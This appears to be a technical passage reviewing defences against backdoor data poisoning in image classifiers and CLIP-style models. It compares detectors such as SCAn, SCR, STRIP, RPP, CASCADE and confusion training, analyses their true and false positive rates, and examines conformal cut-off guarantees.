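SCAn replaces the fixed limit with a comparison between classes. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced both SCAn and TaCT, an attack that defeats Activation Clustering. In TaCT, the trigger works only on images from one chosen class. As in the adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues, correctly labelled images with the trigger make the clean and poisoned activations overlap.

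SCAn treats the network's representation $r$ of an image as the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + e$$

The vector $\mu_t$ is the same for every image in class $t$, and $e$ is variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class, so it can estimate the variation's covariance matrix $S$ from a clean reference set and use it for all classes.

To split a class, SCAn assigns its images to two groups at random and estimates the groups' centres, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. It then computes the direction $v = S^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$, which best separates the groups relative to ordinary variation. It regroups the images along $v$ and repeats until the groups stop changing. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which all classes vary, so SCAn is less likely than 2-means to split a class of traffic signs into bright and dark photographs.

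Next it measures how much better two centres fit the class than one:

$$J_t = \sum_{r} \Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_j)^\top S^{-1}(r-\mu_j)\Big]$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that the image belongs to. Two centres fit almost any class better than one, so a positive $J_t$ means little by itself. SCAn compares it with the median over all classes and divides the difference by the median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a class from that median), with a scaling constant. It flags the class if the result exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.4, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms.

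Tang and colleagues tested the screening step on 1,376 traffic-sign models with TaCT backdoors. At a threshold that caught 95% of the attacked classes, Activation Clustering also flagged 77.5% of the unattacked ones, while SCAn flagged 0.15%. On 320 CIFAR-10 models, the figures were 21.1% for Activation Clustering and 0% for SCAn. These are percentages of classes, so they are not comparable with a false positive rate calculated over samples.

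SCAn has done worse in later tests with fewer poisons. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 TaCT poisons on CIFAR-10. When Qi and colleagues used 150, SCAn caught none. Yuan and colleagues trained 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and found that, at a 1% poison rate, SCAn picked the right class less than 20% of the time.

Comparing classes also requires most of them to be clean. With a clean reference set of 1% of the data, SCAn began to miss attacked classes when the attacker targeted eight or more of the 43 traffic signs. When Yuan and colleagues attacked five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, SCAn caught no poisoned samples.

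### SCR and individual baselines

SCAn describes ordinary variation with one covariance matrix for all classes. Yang and colleagues' method, SCR, instead uses 30 trusted images per class to estimate how the network would represent each image without a trigger.

SCR starts from a network trained on the suspect data and takes a late layer's representation $h_i$ of each image. It then tries to reconstruct $h_i$ as a blend of the representations $h_j^r$ of the trusted images in the same class, choosing the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that minimise

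$$\Big\|h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j^r\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0,\ \ \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages the blend from relying on only a few images. For a picture of a brown dog on grass, for instance, the blend might give most of its weight to trusted pictures of brown dogs and of dogs on grass. The trusted images don't contain the trigger, so a blend of them should not reproduce the trigger's effect.

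The residual is whatever the blend fails to explain:

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j^r$$

A large residual alone is weak evidence, since 30 trusted images cannot cover every kind of dog. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images in a class share. It models the residuals of class $c$ as a mixture of two normal distributions with equal spread, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift $u_c$:

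$$p(r) = (1-\pi_c)\,\mathcal{N}(0, I) + \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(u_c, I)$$

It fits the share $\pi_c$ and the shift $u_c$ by alternately estimating how likely each image is to belong to the shifted group and updating the share and shift from those estimates.

Natural differences can also produce a shift, so SCR compares the length of the shift across classes. With $d$ the number of dimensions, it computes

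$$U_c = \frac{\|u_c\|}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad Z_c = \frac{U_c - \text{median}(U)}{\text{MAD}(U)}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation. SCR keeps every image in a class unless $Z_c$ is above 10.

Within a flagged class, an image's suspicion score is the component of its residual along the shared shift, $s_i = r_i \cdot u_c/\|u_c\|$. To set the cut-off, SCR reconstructs each trusted image from the other 29 and scores it the same way. It then flags images that score more than about 2.5 standard deviations above the trusted images' mean score, a level that about 1% of clean images should exceed.

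### Results over twelve attacks

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. They used nine of these on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, because the other three did not produce strong enough backdoors there. Most poison rates were 1% or 5%. The table gives the average TPR and FPR for SCR and eight other methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
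| SCR | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |
| SPECTRE | 85.95% / 3.09% | 65.58% / 0.59% | 66.13% / 0.29% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.17% / 5.01% | 68.82% / 5.05% | 77.82% / 5.04% |
| Beatrix | 81.17% / 3.88% | 37.40% / 3.73% | 53.73% / 10.55% |
| Confusion training | 80.27% / 2.84% | 61.95% / 1.31% | 87.00% / 1.23% |
| PSBD | 74.07% / 19.94% | 54.76% / 2.46% | 53.02% / 4.08% |
| AGPD | 71.19% / 4.08% | 43.32% / 0.18% | 63.93% / 15.77% |
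| FLARE | 41.25% / 10.25% | 52.69% / 1.08% | 33.26% / 0.25% |
| SCAn | 39.99% / 0.00% | 65.91% / 0.00% | 65.73% / 0.00% |

Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between features, and SAM-Beatrix applies a similar test to a model trained to make the backdoor more visible. PSBD checks how predictions change when parts of the network are randomly switched off, and FLARE combines information from several layers. SPECTRE had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the target class and the number of poisons.

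SCR's TPR never fell below 98.2%, while every other method fell below 80% on at least one attack on each dataset. On the three unpoisoned datasets, SCR flagged no class and removed nothing. These are the strongest results of any method described so far, but they come from the researchers who designed SCR and cover only attacks with a single target class.

The researchers also changed one part of SCR at a time to see how much each contributed.

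| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% |
| No class screening | 99.81% / 47.07% | 99.87% / 56.22% | 99.81% / 63.03% |
| Class average in place of the blend | 90.51% / 0.58% | 77.48% / 0.01% | 44.44% / 0.04% |
| Nearest trusted image in place of the blend | 18.13% / 0.16% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 0.00% |
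| Size of the residual as the score | 70.23% / 0.72% | 15.97% / 0.02% | 25.48% / 0.03% |

Without class screening, SCR still catches nearly every poisoned sample but discards about half or more of the clean data. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR always finds some shift, even in a clean class, where it reflects an accidental pattern in the images. The images that produced the pattern score high along it. The trusted images were not used to find it, so they score lower, and the cut-off is therefore too low.

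By contrast, replacing the blend with a simpler baseline lowers both the true and false positive rates. Screening probably explains much of this drop. On Tiny ImageNet, the version with a class average caught 44.44% of the poisons, or four ninths, averaged over the nine attacks. This would be the result if it caught every poison in four attacks and none in the other five.

### When screening flags the wrong classes

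With class screening, a single decision can determine the fate of all the poisons. Suppose there are $C$ classes of equal size and only one is attacked. Let $s$ be the probability that the method flags the attacked class, and $m$ the average number of unattacked classes it flags. If flagging the attacked class catches a share $t$ of the poisons and discards a share $a$ of its clean samples, and each wrongly flagged class loses a share $b$, then approximately

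$$\text{TPR} = s\,t, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{s\,a + m\,b}{C}$$

For SCR on CIFAR-10, the results with and without screening imply that $a$ is about 20% and $b$ about 50%. Wrongly flagging one class would therefore raise the FPR by about five percentage points, from 2% to 7%.

SCAn is an example of a method with a low $s$. It failed to identify the attacked class in 13 of the 30 tests by Yang and colleagues. In the other 17, it caught at least 90% of the poisons with an FPR of 0.00%. Its average TPR of 40% on CIFAR-10 therefore combines tests in which it worked very well with tests in which it didn't work at all.

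SCAn's average FPR of 0.00% is too low. Yang and colleagues print dashes for the failed tests, so the average excludes any clean images that SCAn removed from the wrong class. In Qi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, SCAn flagged between 1.6% and 2.0% of the clean images in the three attacks where it caught no poisons, and 2.4% when there was no attack.

AGPD, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, can flag far too many classes as attacked. For each image, it computes a gradient, the direction of change in the network's activations that would make the image's label more likely. These directions are usually similar within a clean class but more spread out in an attacked one, where clean and poisoned images share a label but have different activations. AGPD flags classes with an unusually large spread, then repeatedly removes images from them whose gradients point away from that of a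 trusted image.

In its original paper, AGPD had an average TPR of 99.9% and an FPR of 0.14% on Tiny ImageNet, mostly at a poison rate of 10%. Yang and colleagues tested it on the same dataset at lower poison rates. Against four attacks, it caught at least 96.8% of the poisons but flagged 33% to 37% of the clean images. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, each with 0.5% of the images, so AGPD must have flagged images in at least 67 classes to find the poisons in one. Against three other attacks, it caught no poisons and flagged almost no images.

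One possible cause is AGPD's fallback rule, which flags every class whose spread exceeds a fixed limit of 0.3 when no class stands out. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this limit with results from CIFAR-10, and it may be too low for a dataset with 200 classes. Neither paper tests this explanation.

AGPD can also make both mistakes at once. On CIFAR-10, it missed every poisoned image from LC, a clean-label attack, and flagged 15.7% of the clean images. Each class holds only about 10% of the clean images, so AGPD must have flagged images from at least two classes in some runs.

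An attacker can also try to keep the target class from standing out. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label attack whose poisons largely overlap with clean images of the target class. Beatrix, like SCAn, flags a class when its anomaly score exceeds about 7.4. Under this attack, the target class scored 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would probably flag many clean classes.

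Defenders cannot measure the TPR or FPR, but they can count the flagged classes. If a method flags 67 of 200 classes, either the attack is unusually broad or the screening has failed, and it would be sensible to investigate before deleting a third of the dataset. The count is less helpful when a method flags one wrong class or none, because both results look plausible.

### False positives concentrated in one class

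Even when screening flags the right class, the overall FPR can make the damage look small. The false positives all come from that class, but the FPR divides them by the clean samples in the whole dataset. With $C$ equal classes and one flagged, the share of the flagged class's clean samples that the defender loses is roughly $C$ times the overall FPR. For SCR this gives:

| Dataset | Classes | Average FPR | Share of the flagged class's clean images lost |
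|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.96% | about 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.43% | about 43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.23% | about 46% |

SCR has its lowest overall FPR on Tiny ImageNet, but the flagged class appears to lose the largest share of its images there, so comparing the three FPRs directly would be misleading.

The results against some individual attacks look worse. Against TaCT on CIFAR-10, the FPR was 5.94%, which means the defense removed about 2,900 clean images, or 58% of the target class, along with about 1,000 poisons. On CIFAR-100, the FPR against the same attack was only 0.98%, but that amounts to nearly all of the 500 clean images in one class.

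These shares are upper limits, because SCR may sometimes flag a second class. It evidently did so against TaCT on Tiny ImageNet, where the FPR of 0.56% amounts to about 560 clean images, more than the 500 in the target class. Unless this happened often, the attacked class still lost far more than the 1% of its clean images that the cut-off was meant to flag.

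## Setting the cut-off from trusted clean data

SCR sets its cut-off within a flagged class by scoring trusted images, and a defender can do the same for a whole dataset. The defender scores a clean reference set and picks the cut-off that flags a chosen share of it, such as 5%. If the clean training samples have similar scores, the detector will flag about 5% of them too. The defender can therefore choose the FPR in advance without guessing the number of poisons, but can't also choose the TPR.

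### STRIP and SentiNet

STRIP and SentiNet show how widely the TPR can vary at a fixed FPR. STRIP blends each image with several clean ones and measures the entropy of the model's predictions on the blends. Entropy is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class. Blending a dog with a truck usually spreads the probability over several classes, which raises the entropy. But if the picture of the dog contains a strong trigger, the model keeps predicting the target class whatever the other image shows, so low entropy suggests a trigger. SentiNet pastes the most influential part of an image onto clean images and tests whether the model's predictions for them change.

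In the 2023 comparison by Qi and colleagues, SentiNet's FPR was 5.0% in all 22 tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with or without poison. STRIP's stayed between 9.5% and 11.6%. Rates this steady suggest that the researchers set both cut-offs from clean data, at 5% and 10%. The TPRs were anything but steady, as the CIFAR-10 results show:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | TPR of SentiNet | TPR of STRIP |
|---|---|---|
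| Simple patch | 100% | 100% |
| Label-consistent, a clean-label attack | 2.0% | 100% |
| SIG, a periodic pattern over the whole image | 34.0% | 97.5% |
| TaCT | 100% | 50.7% |
| Adaptive patch | 94.4% | 0.5% |
| Blended picture | 2.2% | 14.0% |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Adaptive blending | 1.4% | 0.9% |

SentiNet needs a trigger confined to one region, unlike a warp or a faint picture that covers the whole image. STRIP needs a trigger strong enough to dominate the model's prediction after the image is blended with another, but the adaptive attacks teach the model to combine the trigger with the rest of the image. Qi and colleagues say that neither detector's assumption holds for many triggers that cover the whole image. STRIP nevertheless caught nearly all of the poisons from SIG, whose trigger covers the whole image, so trigger strength probably matters more to STRIP than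 location.

Even for a single attack, the TPR can vary widely between runs at a fixed FPR. SentiNet's TPR against SIG averaged 34.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 57.1 percentage points, which is consistent with one run that caught nearly all the poisoned samples and two that caught almost none.

The defender could not have determined which case applied by counting the flagged images. STRIP flagged about 5,200 images against the simple patch attack, including all 150 poisons, and about 4,900 against the adaptive blending attack, including one or two of the 150. It flagged about 5,150 in the unpoisoned dataset.

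### The conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use scores on trusted examples to control error rates on new ones. Lin and colleagues use it to set the cut-off in RPP, their detector for imbalanced datasets.

RPP first trains a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way. It then adds random noise to each image's pixels and records how much the predicted probabilities change. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ for image $x$, and $\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_J$ are $J$ samples of noise, the score is

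$$s(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \max_c \big|p_c(x) - p_c(x+\epsilon_j)\big|$$

If adding noise to an image lowers the predicted probability of "dog" from 90% to 60% and changes no other class's probability by more, that noise sample contributes 0.30 to the image's score. Lin and colleagues average over three noise samples. Triggers tend to survive noise, so predictions for poisoned images should change less than those for clean ones, which makes a low score suspicious.

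A fixed cut-off would not suit every dataset. On balanced data the cut-off was around 0.5, but at an imbalance ratio of 200 it was about 0.001. RPP therefore sorts the scores of $n$ trusted images and sets the cut-off at the $k$-th lowest, where

$$k = \lceil \alpha(n+1) \rceil$$

Here $\alpha$ is the FPR the defender wants, and the brackets mean rounding up. RPP flags every image that scores at or below the cut-off.

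The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Take a new clean image from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Together they give $n+1$ scores.
2. Nothing distinguishes the new image from the others, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$.
3. RPP flags the new image exactly when its rank is $k$ or lower, assuming no ties.
4. The probability of this is $k/(n+1)$. Rounding up adds less than 1 to $k$, so the probability is below $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$.

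The argument holds for any model, any attack and any shape of score distribution. In their main tests, Lin and colleagues used $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 5\%$. Then $\alpha(n+1)$ is 5.05, so the cut-off is the sixth-lowest trusted score. A new clean image has a 6 in 101 chance of scoring at or below the cut-off, so the expected FPR is 5.9%, just within the bound of 6.0%.

This 5.9% is an average over all the trusted sets the defender might have drawn. For any one set, the FPR may be higher or lower, and it follows a beta distribution with variance

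$$\frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}$$

In the example, the standard deviation of the FPR is 2.3 percentage points. About 44% of trusted sets would give an FPR above 6.0%, and about 6% would give one above 10%. Lin and colleagues state the bound as if it held for each trusted set, but the beta distribution in their proof contradicts this. More trusted images reduce the spread. With 1,000 images, the expected FPR is 5.1% and the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

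### RPP's false positives in practice

Lin and colleagues tested RPP against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at five levels of imbalance. The averages and counts below come from their individual results.

| Imbalance ratio | Average TPR | Average FPR | Range of FPR | Attacks with FPR above 6.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 94.9% | 9.1% | 3.2% to 19.6% | 7 of 10 |
| 2 | 91.2% | 10.8% | 3.2% to 24.7% | 7 of 10 |
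| 10 | 86.1% | 10.8% | 3.2% to 20.1% | 7 of 10 |
| 100 | 71.3% | 13.2% | 3.4% to 24.9% | 8 of 10 |
| 200 | 59.2% | 13.0% | 3.8% to 23.3% | 9 of 10 |

On the most imbalanced data, RPP still did better than the 12 detectors it was compared with. The next best, IBD-PSC, had an average TPR of 43.2% and an average FPR of 24.2%. But RPP's FPR exceeded the bound in 38 of the 50 tests. An unlucky trusted set cannot explain the highest values, because the chance that 100 suitable images would give an FPR of 24.9% or more is about one in eight million. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, the FPR was between 10.9% and 24.3%.

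The weak point is the assumption that clean images under inspection do not differ from trusted ones. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues test a case where this assumption should hold. They set aside 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, drew a trusted set from these at random and measured the FPR on the rest, repeating this 300 times. With 100 trusted images and $\alpha = 5\%$, they report FPRs between 4.0% and 5.5%, even for models trained on heavily imbalanced data. They call these figures 95th percentiles, but the beta distribution puts the 95th percentile near 10%, so the figures are probably closer to averages. Either way, the rule seems to work when both groups come from the same pool, which suggests that the two groups probably differed in some way in the main tests.

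One possible difference between the inspected and trusted images is that the model had trained only on the inspected ones, though Lin and colleagues do not say whether this was so in the main tests. Models usually fit their training images more closely than new ones, which could make their predictions on those images more stable under noise and the images more likely to be flagged. If so, longer training should raise the FPR. But in a test with a patch attack on balanced data, the FPR fell from 9.8% after 20 passes through the data to 4.5% after 100. At an imbalance ratio of 200, it rose only from 14.4% to 15.4%. These results support the explanation weakly at best.

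The trusted set may also differ from the dataset in its mix of classes. If the trusted set has equal numbers from each class but the dataset does not, images from the large class may have unusually stable predictions and fall below the cut-off too often. In one set of patch-attack tests on Tiny ImageNet, the FPR reached 31.2%, but it was at most 4.7% when the trusted set had the same class mix as the dataset. Matching the class mix helped much less in the ten-attack comparison on CIFAR-10. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the average FPR fell only from 13.2% to 12.6%, and the highest was still 23.0%. Class mix also cannot easily explain an FPR of 19.6% on balanced data.

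The appendices therefore do not establish the cause. The false positive rate on balanced data also varied by attack, from 3.2% to 19.6%, although the guarantee should hold for any attack. Poisoning may itself change how the model processes the clean images in the same training set.

A defender could remove the difference in training by splitting the suspect data in half and training a model on each half. Each model would then score the other half and the trusted images, none of which it had trained on. However, each would train on only half of the poisons and might learn a weaker backdoor. Lin and colleagues do not test this approach.

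### A stricter rule for run-time detection

The assumption is easier to satisfy at run time, when the model has trained on neither the trusted samples nor the inputs being checked. Xian, Wang and colleagues had already developed a conformal method for this setting in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023). The score measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the average of the trusted samples, relative to their spread, and high scores are treated as suspicious.

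Their guarantee is also stronger, because it limits the FPR for nearly every trusted set and not just on average. If $\delta$ is the chance of failure the defender will accept, the cut-off flags only a share

$$\alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the trusted samples. The FPR then stays at or below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 trusted samples, the number they use by default, and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A defender who wants an FPR of at most 5% must therefore set the cut-off so high that it flags only about 7 of the 1,000.

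This is very cautious, because under the beta distribution, a cut-off that flagged nearly 40 of the 1,000 would give the same assurance and catch more poisons. Xian and colleagues' rule also needs at least 738 trusted samples to guarantee an FPR of 5% at this level of confidence, so the 100 images that RPP uses would be too few.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, under ten attacks, their measured FPRs closely followed the limits they chose. They used a different score from Lin and colleagues and ten times as many trusted samples, so the comparison does not show what caused RPP's excess false positives. But it is consistent with the view that the method works when the model has not trained on any of the samples involved.

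### No matching limit on missed poisons

Xian and colleagues point out that nobody can prove anything about the true positive rate without assumptions about the poisoned data. The attacker chooses the trigger and can therefore move the poisoned samples' scores anywhere. This doesn't affect the guarantee on the false positive rate, which uses only clean samples that the defender already has.

Scores that qualify for the same FPR guarantee can differ greatly in quality. In their results against WaNet on traffic signs, their own score had an AUC of 99%, STRIP's had 54%, and a score based on mean absolute deviation had 21%. A defender could calibrate all three to an FPR of 5%, but with the last one, most poisoned inputs would look less suspicious than most clean ones.

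Xian and colleagues derive the best possible score by assuming normally distributed data, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds a fixed pattern of known size. Under these assumptions, only one trigger is consistent with a given backdoored model, so the defender can work out what poisoned inputs look like and choose the score with the highest TPR at any FPR. Deep networks do not satisfy these assumptions, and the score the researchers use in practice is not guaranteed to achieve the highest TPR.

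Lin and colleagues claim that RPP is guaranteed to flag a poisoned image if the trigger is large enough. They prove that the image's score is at least a certain value, which falls as the trigger grows. But RPP flags low scores, so a guarantee would have to show that the score is at most the cut-off. The theorem assumes an upper limit on the score, and the algorithm uses the cut-off as that limit. This assumes that RPP will flag the image, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

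The high TPRs in the tests therefore apply to the attacks tested and are not guaranteed for others. In one test, an attacker weakened the trigger and raised the poison rate to 10% to keep the ASR above 90%. RPP caught 99.7% of the poisoned samples on balanced data but only 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200, with an FPR of 23.0%.

### Calibrating on suspected poisons

A conformal method can limit the share of missed poisons if the defender has examples of poisons to calibrate on. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) try to find such examples in the suspect dataset. Their detector, CASCADE, cleans the image-caption pairs used to train models such as CLIP.

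CASCADE first looks for captions that do not fit their images. It uses a pre-trained captioning model to convert each image into the kind of representation a fitting caption would have. It then compares the image's similarity to this representation with its similarity to the actual caption. If an attacker has captioned a deer as a cat, the two similarities should differ widely. CASCADE treats the 100 pairs with the largest differences as known poisons, accepts pairs with clearly small differences as clean, and leaves the rest undecided.

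For the undecided pairs, CASCADE looks only at the caption. Its score $a$ is one minus the caption's average similarity to the captions of the 100 suspected poisons. Poisoned captions usually name the same target, so they should score low. CASCADE also scores each of the 100 against the other 99 and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of the 100 that score at least } a}{101}$$

The method accepts a pair as clean if $p$ is at most a chosen level $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, it accepts a pair only if no more than four of the 100 suspected poisons score as high as the caption. By the same ranking argument, it would wrongly accept at most 5% of the undecided poisons, but it sets no limit on the FPR.

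This guarantee assumes that the 100 pairs are a random sample of the poisons, but CASCADE picks the pairs with the most obvious mismatches. In tests of eight attacks, between 2% and 8% of the chosen pairs were clean. The guarantee also does not cover poisons that CASCADE accepted as clean in the first stage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the random-sample assumption is an idealisation and rely on experiments to show that the method tolerates departures from it.

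On about 3.3 million pairs with a poison rate of 0.5%, CASCADE's FPR at 100% TPR averaged 5.79% over nine attacks, compared with 7.85% for Huang and colleagues' detector. CASCADE's rate ranged from 3.20% for a blended picture to 15.44% for BadCLIP, an attack designed for this kind of model. At the average rate, catching all of the roughly 16,500 poisons would also remove about 190,000 clean pairs, for a precision of 8%. Finding the cut-off for 100% TPR requires knowing which pairs are poisoned, so these figures do not test the conformal rule.

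Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method. These attackers optimised the trigger to make the image resemble the target captions, which raised the FPR at 100% TPR to 8.76%. When the attackers also replaced the standard captions with varied descriptions of the target, this FPR rose to 11.38%.

Even a defender with representative samples of both clean and poisoned data could not always keep both error rates within set limits, because a single cut-off determines both. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores two standard deviations apart, a cut-off that caught 95% of the poisons had an FPR of 36%. A cut-off with an FPR of 5% catches only 64% of them.

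## Training a model so that poisoned samples stand out

To lower both error rates at once, a defender needs scores that separate clean and poisoned samples more widely. Most of the detectors described so far train a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way and then look for a difference. Qi and colleagues argue that this wastes the defender's main advantage, which is that he can train any model he likes on the data after the attacker has handed it over and lost any further influence. Because the detection model is never deployed, it can classify poorly as long as it treats poisoned and clean samples differently.

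### What control over training guarantees

Letting the defender also choose the training procedure cannot lower the best achievable TPR within a given FPR limit, because ordinary training remains an option. But a particular alternative could do far worse than ordinary training. For example, stopping before the first training step would leave the defender with a random network.

The defender can't measure the TPR, so he can't try several procedures and choose the one with the highest TPR. The result also assumes a fixed dataset, but an attacker who knows the procedure can design poisons to evade it. So the argument for controlling the training must depend on how well specific procedures do in experiments.

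### Confusion training

The procedure that Qi and colleagues propose starts with an ordinary model trained on the suspect data, backdoor included. The defender then trains it for another 6,000 steps on two batches at a time. One batch comes from the suspect data, with its labels as they stand. The other comes from the clean reference set, with labels that are random but always wrong. The combined loss is

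$$\ell = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ell_{\text{suspect}} + \frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}$$

With $\lambda = 20$, the wrongly labelled images carry 95% of the weight.

A trusted picture of a dog might be labelled "ship" at one step and "frog" at the next, so the model loses its ability to recognise dogs. But no trusted picture contains the trigger, so the changing labels do not weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, which the suspect batches keep reinforcing. The defender then runs the model on every training sample and flags those whose given label the model still predicts. This does not require guessing the number of poisoned samples or choosing a cut-off.

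The wrong labels change at every step because a large network could memorise fixed ones. It would then fit both the trusted images and the whole suspect dataset, and the defender would flag everything. The correct label is excluded because a model that guessed at random among ten classes would match the label of one clean image in ten. Training the model to avoid the correct label lowers the FPR below 10%. The trusted images don't need human labels, because the initial backdoored model classifies ordinary images well enough to supply them.

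A rough calculation shows how the effect of the weighting depends on the number of classes. Suppose the model cannot tell trusted images from clean suspect ones. It then does best on a clean image by giving each label a probability equal to that label's share of the weight. With ten classes, the correct label gets 5% and each of the nine wrong ones about 10.6%, so the model predicts a wrong label and the defender does not flag the image. With more than 20 classes, the correct label gets a larger share than any wrong one. In a 43-class dataset, for example, each wrong label gets only about 2.3%, so the model would predict the correct label and the defender would flag the image.

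The method also works in practice on datasets with many classes, probably because it runs in six rounds. After each round, the defender ranks the whole dataset by loss and trains the next model only on the samples with the lowest loss. This subset should include the poisoned samples, but it leaves out most clean images and their correct labels. The table shows the subsets for CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples.

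| Round | Images in the suspect batches' pool | Poison rate if all 150 poisons remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 6 | 500 | 30% |

The model from the last round then sorts the full dataset into images it fits and images it doesn't. Before flagging anything, the defender compares the two groups within each class and suspects the class only if two normal distributions describe the images' representations much better than one. The shrinking subsets keep the running time down. Cleansing CIFAR-10 took 150 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 77 for Spectral Signatures.

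### Detection results and the size of the reference set

Qi and colleagues ran eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on a traffic-sign dataset, with 2,000 trusted images in each case. They repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with only 250 trusted images. Each cell gives the TPR followed by the FPR.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 2,000 trusted | CIFAR-10, 250 trusted | Traffic signs, 2,000 trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
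| None | – / 2.2% | – / 12.5% | – / 3.3% |
| Simple patch | 100% / 1.0% | 100% / 14.4% | 100% / 0.0% |
| Trojan | 100% / 1.8% | 100% / 11.0% | 100% / 0.5% |
| Blended picture | 100% / 1.6% | 100% / 19.3% | 100% / 0.4% |
| Label-consistent | 100% / 0.7% | 100% / 13.7% | not tested |
| SIG | 100% / 0.3% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 0.5% |
| Dynamic, a different trigger for each image | 99.8% / 1.4% | 96.2% / 15.8% | 99.2% / 1.8% |
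| ISSBA, an invisible trigger for each image | 100% / 0.7% | 99.8% / 5.4% | not tested |
| WaNet | 96.5% / 0.3% | 95.6% / 10.8% | 99.6% / 0.6% |
| TaCT | 100% / 1.5% | 100% / 16.8% | 98.5% / 2.4% |
| Adaptive patch | 96.0% / 2.8% | 84.3% / 17.2% | 94.2% / 2.6% |
| Adaptive blending | 96.2% / 3.5% | 92.7% / 21.4% | 98.3% / 1.6% |

With 2,000 trusted images, the method averages a TPR of 99.0% and an FPR of 1.4% on CIFAR-10, and 98.9% and 1.2% on the traffic signs. None of the seven detectors it was compared with caught more than 80% of the poisons in every test. Its precision is lower because most of the CIFAR-10 attacks used only 150 poisons. Against adaptive blending, it would remove about 1,745 clean images to catch 144 poisons.

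Reducing the reference set to 250 images raised the average FPR more than ninefold, to 13.4%, but lowered the average TPR only to 97.1%. Qi and colleagues explain that a small set represents the clean data poorly. With 25 pictures per class, the model unlearns only the features that those pictures show. If no trusted picture shows a dog lying down, the model may still recognise a sleeping dog in the suspect data, and the defender will then flag it. The trigger appears in no trusted picture whatever the size of the set, so the model still fits the poisoned samples about as well as before. Class screening must also have got worse, because an FPR of 21.4% is more than two classes' worth of clean images, which means at least one run flagged images in three or more classes.

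SIG, ISSBA and WaNet have the lowest FPRs in that column and are also the only three attacks with 1,000 or more poisons. The distillation rounds may explain this. The last subset holds 500 images, which could all be poisons in those three attacks. In an attack with 150 poisons, at least 350 of the 500 are clean, and training on them with their correct labels helps the model fit other clean images.

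In these experiments, the trusted images came from the test split of the same dataset, so they matched the clean training data as well as one could hope. Qi and colleagues suggest that a defender might take and label their own photographs. These would probably cover the training data less well than the same number of test images, and so have the same kind of effect on the FPR.

On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the method caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images from three attacks with an FPR of 0.1%. Qi and colleagues suggest that clean images are harder to memorise when the dataset is large and the task difficult. But an average class holds 0.1% of the images, so an FPR of 0.1% is about one class's worth of clean photographs. The number of classes may account for much of the improvement. On 600,000 program files from a malware dataset, which has only two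 classes, the FPR was 3.0% with poison and 4.0% without.

### Networks and attacks that cause trouble

The success of confusion training also depends on the network, so control over training doesn't by itself guarantee that poisoned samples will stand out. ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 gave TPRs close to 100% in most tests, with FPRs below 5%. VGG16 and DenseNet121 failed often, even though Qi and colleagues tuned the settings for each. They attribute the failures to the two networks being hard to train, since VGG16 lacks the shortcut connections that make deep networks easier to train and DenseNet121 is very deep. A defender can avoid the problem by cleaning the data with ResNet18 and then training another network on the cleaned data.

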